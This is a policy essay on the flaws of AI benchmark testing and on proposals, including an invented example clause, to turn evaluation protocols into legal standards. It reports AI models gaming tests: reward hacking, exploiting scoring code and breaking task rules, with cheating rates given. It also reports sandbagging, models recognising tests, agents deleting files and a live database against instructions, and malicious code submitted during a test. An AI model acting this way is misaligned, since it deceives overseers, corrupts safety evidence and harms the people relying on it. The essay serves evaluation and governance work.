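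Saturation does little harm to a rule that sets a minimum. A hospital that needs correct answers to routine questions is no worse off if every leading model can give them, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a saturated benchmark may still work as a coarse filter. Saturation does more harm when a developer uses a test to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), by early 2026 models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks in METR's main test suite, so the suite could no longer show the upper limit of their abilities.

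The comparison with a safe reference model in the EU's code of practice has a similar weakness. If both models score 97%, the new one could be far more capable without the comparison showing it.

A published revision schedule, like Euro NCAP's for car tests, can work for AI tests too, but revising them every three years would be too slow. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more questions stayed useful longer, and that those written by experts seemed to as well. El Filali and Bedar report that Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, advises starting with tasks so hard that the best models solve between 0.1% and 10% of them.

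### Contamination

Unlike a steel bolt in a hardness test, a language model can score well on a benchmark from memory. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, which may include the test questions, their answers or close variants.

According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI found that scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much a model had seen of the software projects the tasks came from. It also found that many of the tasks models often failed had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure raises the score and faulty checks lower it, so readers can't detect either error from the total score.

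Even partial contamination can make a test score misleading. Suppose a model solves 60% of new tasks but 95% of those it has seen in training. If it has seen a fifth of the benchmark, it will score 67%. It would then meet a contract's pass mark of 65%, although it would score only 60% on entirely new tasks.

Test makers can try to prevent memorisation by keeping the questions secret, as NIST does with its face photographs. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but their sample included only four private benchmarks. Models can also improve until they all score near the top, even on secret questions. The finding is therefore a reason to replace private questions regularly, but it is only weak evidence about whether secrecy prevents memorisation.

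OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends guarding against memorised answers and answers found online by using private or newly written tasks, and by checking whether the model can recite details of a task before it starts to solve it. Like Europe's road tests for cars, new tasks are hard to prepare for. But they may be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes scores from different years less comparable.

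### Weak elicitation

A capable model can look harmless if testers choose a bad prompt, set too small a budget, or provide poor tools.

In tests on simulated computer networks, the UK's AISI raised the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens. OpenAI reports that this improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at 100 million. Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. GPT-5.5 did better in long hacking exercises when the harness kept relevant information from earlier steps available.

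A low success rate can also mislead if attempts are cheap. If an attempt costs $20 and one in 50 succeeds, a success costs $1,000 on average, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI therefore suggests that testers consider reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. If performance is still improving when the budget runs out, it wants them to call the result a lower bound.

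OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models, and it asks outside testers to include at least one run with its own coding agent, Codex. Following its advice would tend to make its models score as more dangerous. That makes the advice more credible, although high scores are also good advertising.

Engineers guard against test setups that would understate a problem by prescribing an unfavourable case. German noise forecasts, for example, assume that a house is downwind of the turbines. AI testers can't simply do the same, because nobody knows in advance which mix of prompts, tools and budget will get the best performance from a new model. AI test protocols can instead require a minimum effort and a description of what the testers tried.

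A fixed setup is still useful for comparing models. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for all the models in a batch. When it expanded its task suite and moved to the testing software Inspect, it retested models to compare them under the new setup.

### Results that vary between runs

The Princeton researchers who commented on NIST's draft have since extended the study behind their comment. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web research and work with files, and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times under the same conditions and set the models' randomness to zero where they could.

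The consistency of a model's results is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)<sup>2</sup>

where p is the share of runs in which the model solved the task. A task that the model always solves, or never solves, counts as 1. If it succeeds in four of five runs, the value falls to 0.36, and with three of five it is 0.04. The measure therefore rewards an agent that always fails at the same tasks.

Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents handled simulated technical faults well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The earlier finding that overall reliability had improved only slightly held over the longer period, although newer models were better at judging how likely they were to be right. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks with one harness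 each, so the pattern may differ for other kinds of work. They left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

Engineers also get slightly different results when they repeat a measurement. They handle this by taking the measurement several times and reporting the spread. This works well for AI tests too, but it costs several times as much as running the test once.

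But repetition can't establish that serious failures are very rare. American aviation rules set a target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A perfect record on 26 tasks with five runs each would show a rate below about 2.3% at best, and showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 perfect runs. Aviation authorities also require critical flight software to respond the same way every time, which makes each test more informative, but developers of AI agents can't yet offer that consistency.

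### Shortcuts and cheating

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) described models from several developers that got high scores by exploiting faults in METR's scoring code or changing a task's setup. When METR asked, the models showed they understood this was not what the user wanted.

A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements unusable. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard harness. The estimate depended on how METR counted those runs:

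| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A law with a 40-hour threshold would have covered the model under two of the three methods.

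AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* looks at hacking tests in which each task has rules about what the model may do. Every model AISI examined for cheating sometimes tried to break the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates include failed attempts. An AI monitor identified the attempts and may have missed some.

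More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, and AISI takes this as a sign that training methods matter a great deal. Asking the models about their cheating was a poor check, because they described it as wrong less than half the time.

In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published a wider comparison. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. At the lower rate, an agent with 100 opportunities to cheat each week would still do so about once a week. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray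 Swan as saying the target should be "very close to 0%".

The cheating rate also depends on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, compared with 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. xAI's Grok cheated far more than Opus 5.5 in both tests. But if a contract required "cheating below 5%", Opus 5.5 would pass under Gray Swan's test and fail under CheatBench.

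AI testers can check for cheating by reading the record of what a model did, much as an engineering inspector can check a gauge for tampering. AISI does this by hand for its published capability results and says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated them. This review takes time and gets harder as models find less obvious shortcuts. When reviewers checked METR's results for GPT-5.4, the estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6.

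### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but a language model can recognise a test without being designed to, because the wording or setting may look artificial. It might then behave better than it would in use, or deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities, which testers call sandbagging.

Apollo Research, a safety lab, tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when it understood that a high score might lead its developers to remove an ability or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still gave correct answers almost every time. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether its goals match its developers' intentions, compared with 0% of samples without the incentive. The result is reassuring about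 how the model behaves when tested, but it is weaker evidence of how it would behave if it suspected nothing.

This problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reports more signs that the model knew it was being tested. In October, the UK's AISI published a study of a July incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test. When AISI replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

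METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If future models show far fewer such faults, METR says, they may have improved or they may have learned to escape detection. It argues that a test before release can't determine which, and that outside evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out.

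Monitoring how models behave in actual use is the closest equivalent to measuring a car on the road. OpenAI found relevant incidents by monitoring internal use and shared them with METR. But a company can collect such evidence only after it starts using the model, and outsiders see only what the company chooses to share.

### What a score says about harm

A test can accurately measure performance on its own tasks and still be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. The best systems solved 96–97% of the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but the Center for AI Safety found that leading models produced passable work on only about a fifth of a set of real freelance projects, up from 2.5% a year earlier. The two sets of tasks differ, so the results are compatible, but a customer who knew only the SWE-bench figure would expect too much. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team,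 makes a similar point about GPQA on the Epoch AI podcast. Models that do well on it can probably answer other questions of the same kind, which is much less than doing a scientist's job.

Rabanser and colleagues list failures by agents that had seemed capable in internal assessments. In one case, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Machine-learning tests mostly compare models with each other, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, but legal compliance depends on whether one system is good enough for a particular purpose.

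Common tests miss some harms. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance in the United States, describes a test of language models that recommended homes to buyers. The Alliance was looking for "steering", which means suggesting different homes to buyers depending on their race, and found that existing benchmarks were not designed to detect it. People who checked the raw data found invented facts that the automatic scoring had missed. The Alliance also warned that a test can stop working when a company withdraws the AI model that scores the answers.

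For dangerous abilities, a test score is a weaker guide to harm, because the harm also depends on who has access to the model, what those people could do without it, and how well their targets defend themselves.

Engineers checked Germany's wind-farm forecasts against measurements in the field. The same approach suits AI failures that are frequent and visible, such as discriminatory housing advice or wrong refunds. It is of little use for a biological attack or a collapse of the power grid, because the measurements would come only after a disaster had happened. For those risks, regulators have to rely on indirect evidence, such as uplift studies and incidents that caused little damage.

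### Why evaluators keep using imperfect tests

Benchmark developers know about these problems and still defend their work. Burnham argues that a benchmark is informative even if models score 100% on the day of its release, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a definite finding. His colleague Tom Adamczewski saw something close to this with MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs without seeing the original code. Models mastered many of its early tasks before its release. Adamczewski accepts that harder benchmarks cost more, but thinks the value of knowing what AI can do is rising too. He guesses that AI tools roughly double the speed of his work on benchmarks.

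METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol supports this argument. METR could not use its time horizon estimate, but it still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of other leading models and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. However, OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to approve the publication. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

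Imperfect tests are easier to defend where experts can weigh a doubtful score against other evidence than where a single score automatically triggers a duty or penalty, because an automatic rule leaves nobody free to discount a bad result. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, the slides that accompany their study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) are most concerned about benchmarks that are both saturated and flawed, because a near-perfect score can make officials believe they have settled a question. They also say that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation may be especially vulnerable, because officials often can't update them as fast as the benchmarks go out of date.

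## Proposals for making AI evaluation protocols standing references

Most proposals for using evaluation protocols in law give someone the continuing job of maintaining the tests or checking the testers, instead of relying on a fixed list of benchmarks. They differ mainly in who should do that job and who should pay for it.

### A European task force

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the EU appoint a group of vetted independent researchers to write standards for evaluating general-purpose AI models and update them about every twelve months, or sooner after a credible warning. The standards would promote internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The EU's code of practice now requires the first three. An evaluation is portable if another organisation can easily run it on its own systems. The AI Office could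 then load a company's hacking test, swap in a different model or set of tools, and compare the results.

The group could be part of either of two bodies under the AI Act. One is the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Its members must be independent of AI companies, and its legal tasks already include helping to develop evaluation methods. The other is the advisory forum, which can include industry experts. The forum offers a better route to an international standard, because the standards body CEN is a permanent member and has a cooperation agreement with ISO. The panel is better suited to the group's other duties, which include approving outside evaluators and auditing companies' own evaluations.

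Pace is the most serious problem. Each leading company releases a new model about every two months on average, so it could release six between yearly editions. Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that bureaucracy could slow the group down and that it might not match industry salaries. They also warn that having standards could create a false sense of security, since it would be hard to tell whether they work.

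### Auditors with graded levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want private auditors to examine whole companies, using confidential information. Testing a single model isn't enough, they argue, because a company might protect its public service well and still leave the model's weights easy to steal. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

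| Level | Time and access | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly using the model from outside | Abilities that take skilled elicitation to find, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Months, with partial access to the model's internals, internal documents and staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
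| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models and records | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Under their proposal, each audit finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse when these change. A separate body would inspect the auditors' work, modelled on the one that has overseen American company auditors since the Enron accounting scandal.

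A law or contract could easily require "an audit at AAL-2". But the level describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not how demanding the company's safety rules are. An auditor could establish with near certainty that a company followed a weak policy. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet written audit criteria that are both detailed enough and widely accepted. Assurance levels therefore still need an accompanying protocol.

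### Publicly funded research centres

The Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded centres to check the classified US benchmark. It models the plan on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a supplier before the government authorises it. Because developers wouldn't fund the centres, the plan would avoid the conflict of interest in audits that companies pay for.

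The Federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable given the centres' existing contracts and facilities. Time may be the bigger problem, since a test of 20 working days would take 28 of the 30 days of access the government asks for.

### Licensed private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". A government would decide how much risk is acceptable and license private firms, which would compete to find the best ways of keeping AI companies within that limit. Several US bills take up part of the idea under the name "independent verification organizations". The table draws on the overview in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

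| Law or bill | Status | Who has to undergo an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 | Nobody. The state can approve up to five verifiers for a pilot |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | Nobody |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | Nobody. Verifiers could apply for a licence |
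| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced in July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every six months |

An early version of California's act was closer to regulatory markets. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), that version would have had the state's attorney general appoint private regulators for renewable three-year terms. If a certified model injured somebody, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This resembled the presumption of conformity that European manufacturers get by following harmonised standards.

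Legislators dropped both provisions. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria for verifiers by 1 January 2028 and then review those criteria regularly. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Competition between verifiers may reward leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating could go to another agency. California bars verifiers from accepting payment that depends on the result but lets them charge the companies they assess. A company could therefore choose a verifier whose benchmark suits its model.

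Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a common fund and that an independent administrator choose the verifier and pay it from the fund. This would remove the verifier's incentive to please the company, but it would require legislation and several institutions that don't exist yet. Requiring every verifier to use the same protocol would be simpler. This would stop companies from choosing an easy test, but they could still look for a careless verifier.

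Kalkar and colleagues also object that most of these laws focus on models and on catastrophic risks. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an outside assessment. They think a finding should apply only to the version and use that the verifier examined.

### Defined levels of access

Any outside tester depends on what the developer lets it see. The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

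- **AL1:** testers can put questions to the model and read its answers, with little information about how it works.
- **AL2:** testers also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and receive substantial technical information.
- **AL3:** testers have full access, can retrain the model for their tests and receive comprehensive information.

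They match these levels to the code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, and expect the match to change as practice improves. A contract that requires AL2 would therefore keep its meaning, while one that requires "state-of-the-art access" would become more demanding over time.

Time matters too. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

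The main objection is security. Testers can use word probabilities to infer details of a model's design, and a tester who can switch off the safeguards could use the model to cause harm. Charnock and colleagues think that restricted interfaces, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements can probably control these risks. They add that the most promising technical tools, which let testers examine a model without seeing its secrets, are not yet efficient enough for large models. A general requirement for AL3 would therefore be premature.

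### Whether it is too early for standards

Critics fear that early standards would lock in immature methods. Brundage and colleagues warn of this and of Goodhart's law, the tendency of people to optimise for a measure once it becomes a target. Paskov and colleagues worry that extra procedures would discourage new evaluators and make it harder to experiment.

Standards can also favour established companies. An AAL-1 audit would cost about 0.1% of yearly revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but between 6% and 12% for a start-up that brings in $5 million. Large companies can more easily spare staff for committees. California's act requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, and the biggest firms may have the most influence in those groups.

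The opposing argument is that without standards, developers "grade their own homework", as Kalkar and colleagues put it. Frontier companies largely decide what outsiders test, who does the testing, and what the public learns about the results. The lack of standards also favours established companies, because customers more readily trust a well-known developer's own tests than a newcomer's.

Some proposals try to satisfy both sides by standardising only part of the process. Christoph (2026) argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that evaluation methods advance faster than formal standards, so regulators should first agree on a common report format. Each report would state the model version, the testers' access, the elicitation methods, the statistical tests and the types of harm covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then judge an evaluation done for the EU without repeating it, and testers could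 keep using different methods. Kalkar and colleagues would phase in further duties as reliable methods emerge. Until then, testers could report "insufficient evidence", so that a company would gain nothing by withholding information.

A common reporting format takes little effort to adopt and goes out of date slowly, so it is a sensible first step. But a company could fill it in accurately after choosing an easy test and a generous threshold. To prevent that, a rule has to name a method. The rule could then lock in an immature method, especially if it specifies one edition and has no procedure for replacing it.

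### An illustrative clause

The following example clause is invented, as are the protocol and institute it names. It applies to an exemption from outside review that, like the EU code's, depends on a comparison with a "reference model".

> 1. *Method.* A developer may release a new model without an outside review of its hacking ability if a test under the Evaluation Institute's Network Intrusion Protocol, version 3.2, shows that it is no more capable than the reference model.
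> 2. *Versions.* Corrections (3.2.1 and so on) apply on publication. A new version applies 60 days after publication unless the regulator rejects it within 30 days.
> 3. *Hidden tasks.* A tester assigned by the regulator shall give both models at least 2,000 tasks that the developer has not seen. The developer shall provide AL2 access and shall not keep the tasks or train on them.
> 4. *Results near the threshold.* The new model counts as no more capable if the tester is 95% confident that its success rate is less than five percentage points above the reference model's. The developer may request one repeat with new tasks, and the tester shall combine the results. If the evidence is insufficient, the exemption does not apply.
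> 5. *Alternatives.* The regulator may approve another method if the developer shows that it is at least as likely to detect a more capable model.
> 6. *Expiry.* When models from three developers have each solved 90% of the tasks, the Institute shall declare the version expired within 14 days. Tests completed before then remain valid for the model version tested. Later tests under the expired protocol version do not count.
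> 7. *Disputes.* Three experts without ties to the developer or the tester shall decide technical disputes within 20 working days. The exemption does not apply in the meantime.

The version rule resembles the US procedure for toy standards. Corrections apply at once, so nobody has to keep using a formula that its publisher knows is wrong. A US federal regulation could use this rule only if a statute authorized it, because incorporation by reference otherwise covers only the approved edition. The regulator also needs staff who can assess a new version within 30 days.

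The ban on keeping the tasks is hard to check if the model runs on the developer's own computers. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding marked data to the tasks, so that testers can later detect whether a model trained on them. They also describe a trial of protected hardware that keeps each side's secrets from the other. The trial involved Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, and so far the hardware has worked only with small models that were not in commercial use.

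The threshold rule catches the wrong models more often when the test has fewer tasks. Suppose the new model and the reference model are equally capable and each solves about half the tasks. If their results are independent, the new model would qualify for the exemption about 94% of the time with 2,000 tasks, but only about 26% of the time with 200. Because uncertainty in the results counts against the developer, it has a reason to support longer tests. But writing thousands of realistic hacking tasks is expensive, and the Institute would need funding to do it.

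The process for approving alternative methods follows the one for American air-quality models and nuclear plants. The developer has to prove that its method is as good as the protocol at finding danger, because a method that merely gives similar scores could miss the same dangers. The regulator should publish each approval so that a small company can use a method that a larger one has paid to validate.

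Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes about access to an arbitrator and disputes about findings to experts who had no part in the original test. For simplicity, the clause sends both to one panel. An official should appoint the panel's members, since a company that helped choose them could delay a case by objecting to each candidate.

### If the test saturates after four months

Suppose the clause takes effect as a regulation on 1 January, when the reference model solves 50% of the tasks. By 1 May, models from three developers have passed 90%, and the regulator has replaced the reference model with a newer one that solves 97%. No model can score more than three points higher, so without paragraph 6 every new model would qualify for the exemption, however dangerous. The confidence rule wouldn't prevent this, because the results would show with great certainty that the difference was less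 than five points.

Under paragraph 6, the Institute declares version 3.2 expired by 15 May. A company that passed the test in March keeps its exemption for the model version it tested. A company that finishes a model in June needs an outside review or an approved alternative, such as a set of harder tasks. If the Institute publishes version 4.0 on 1 September and the regulator does not object, the new version applies from 31 October. The tester then has to run the reference model on the new tasks, so the regulator must make sure that model is still available.

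For five and a half months, developers have to pay for reviews that some of their models don't need, which is hardest on small companies. But the public would be worse off if the regulator had to amend the rule in the ordinary way. If that took as long as the EPA's 2024 revision, useless tests would continue to exempt new models for about 13 months.

In a contract, the clause works differently because neither side can impose a new version on the other. Suppose a bank signs a three-year contract on 1 January for an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in the bank's network. The supplier promises that its agent will score within five percentage points of the best agent tested under version 3.2, or it will accept a 10% cut in its fee. When the contract is signed, the best agent solves 70% of the tasks and the supplier's agent 66%. By May, the best agent solves 97% and the supplier's 92%. The supplier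 still meets its promise, although its agent misses 8% of the tasks and the best agent only 3%.

The parties therefore replace "the regulator" in paragraph 2 with "both parties" and add a fallback to paragraph 6. After expiry, the last valid result determines the fee until a new version applies. If the parties haven't agreed on a version and margin within 60 days of the version's publication, the expert panel decides. Without that deadline, a supplier that had fallen behind could keep its full fee by refusing to agree.

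The margin has to change along with the test. Suppose the best agent solves 60% of the harder tasks in version 4.0 and the supplier's agent solves 48%. That 12-point gap would reduce the fee under the old five-point margin. To find out whether the supplier has fallen behind, the Institute can run the January versions of both agents on the new tasks. If they are ten points apart there, compared with four under the old version, scaling the margin in proportion raises it to 12.5 points, and the supplier narrowly keeps its full fee. This calculation is possible only with both January versions, so the contract should name a reference agent that the Institute has agreed to keep and require the supplier to preserve its own January version.
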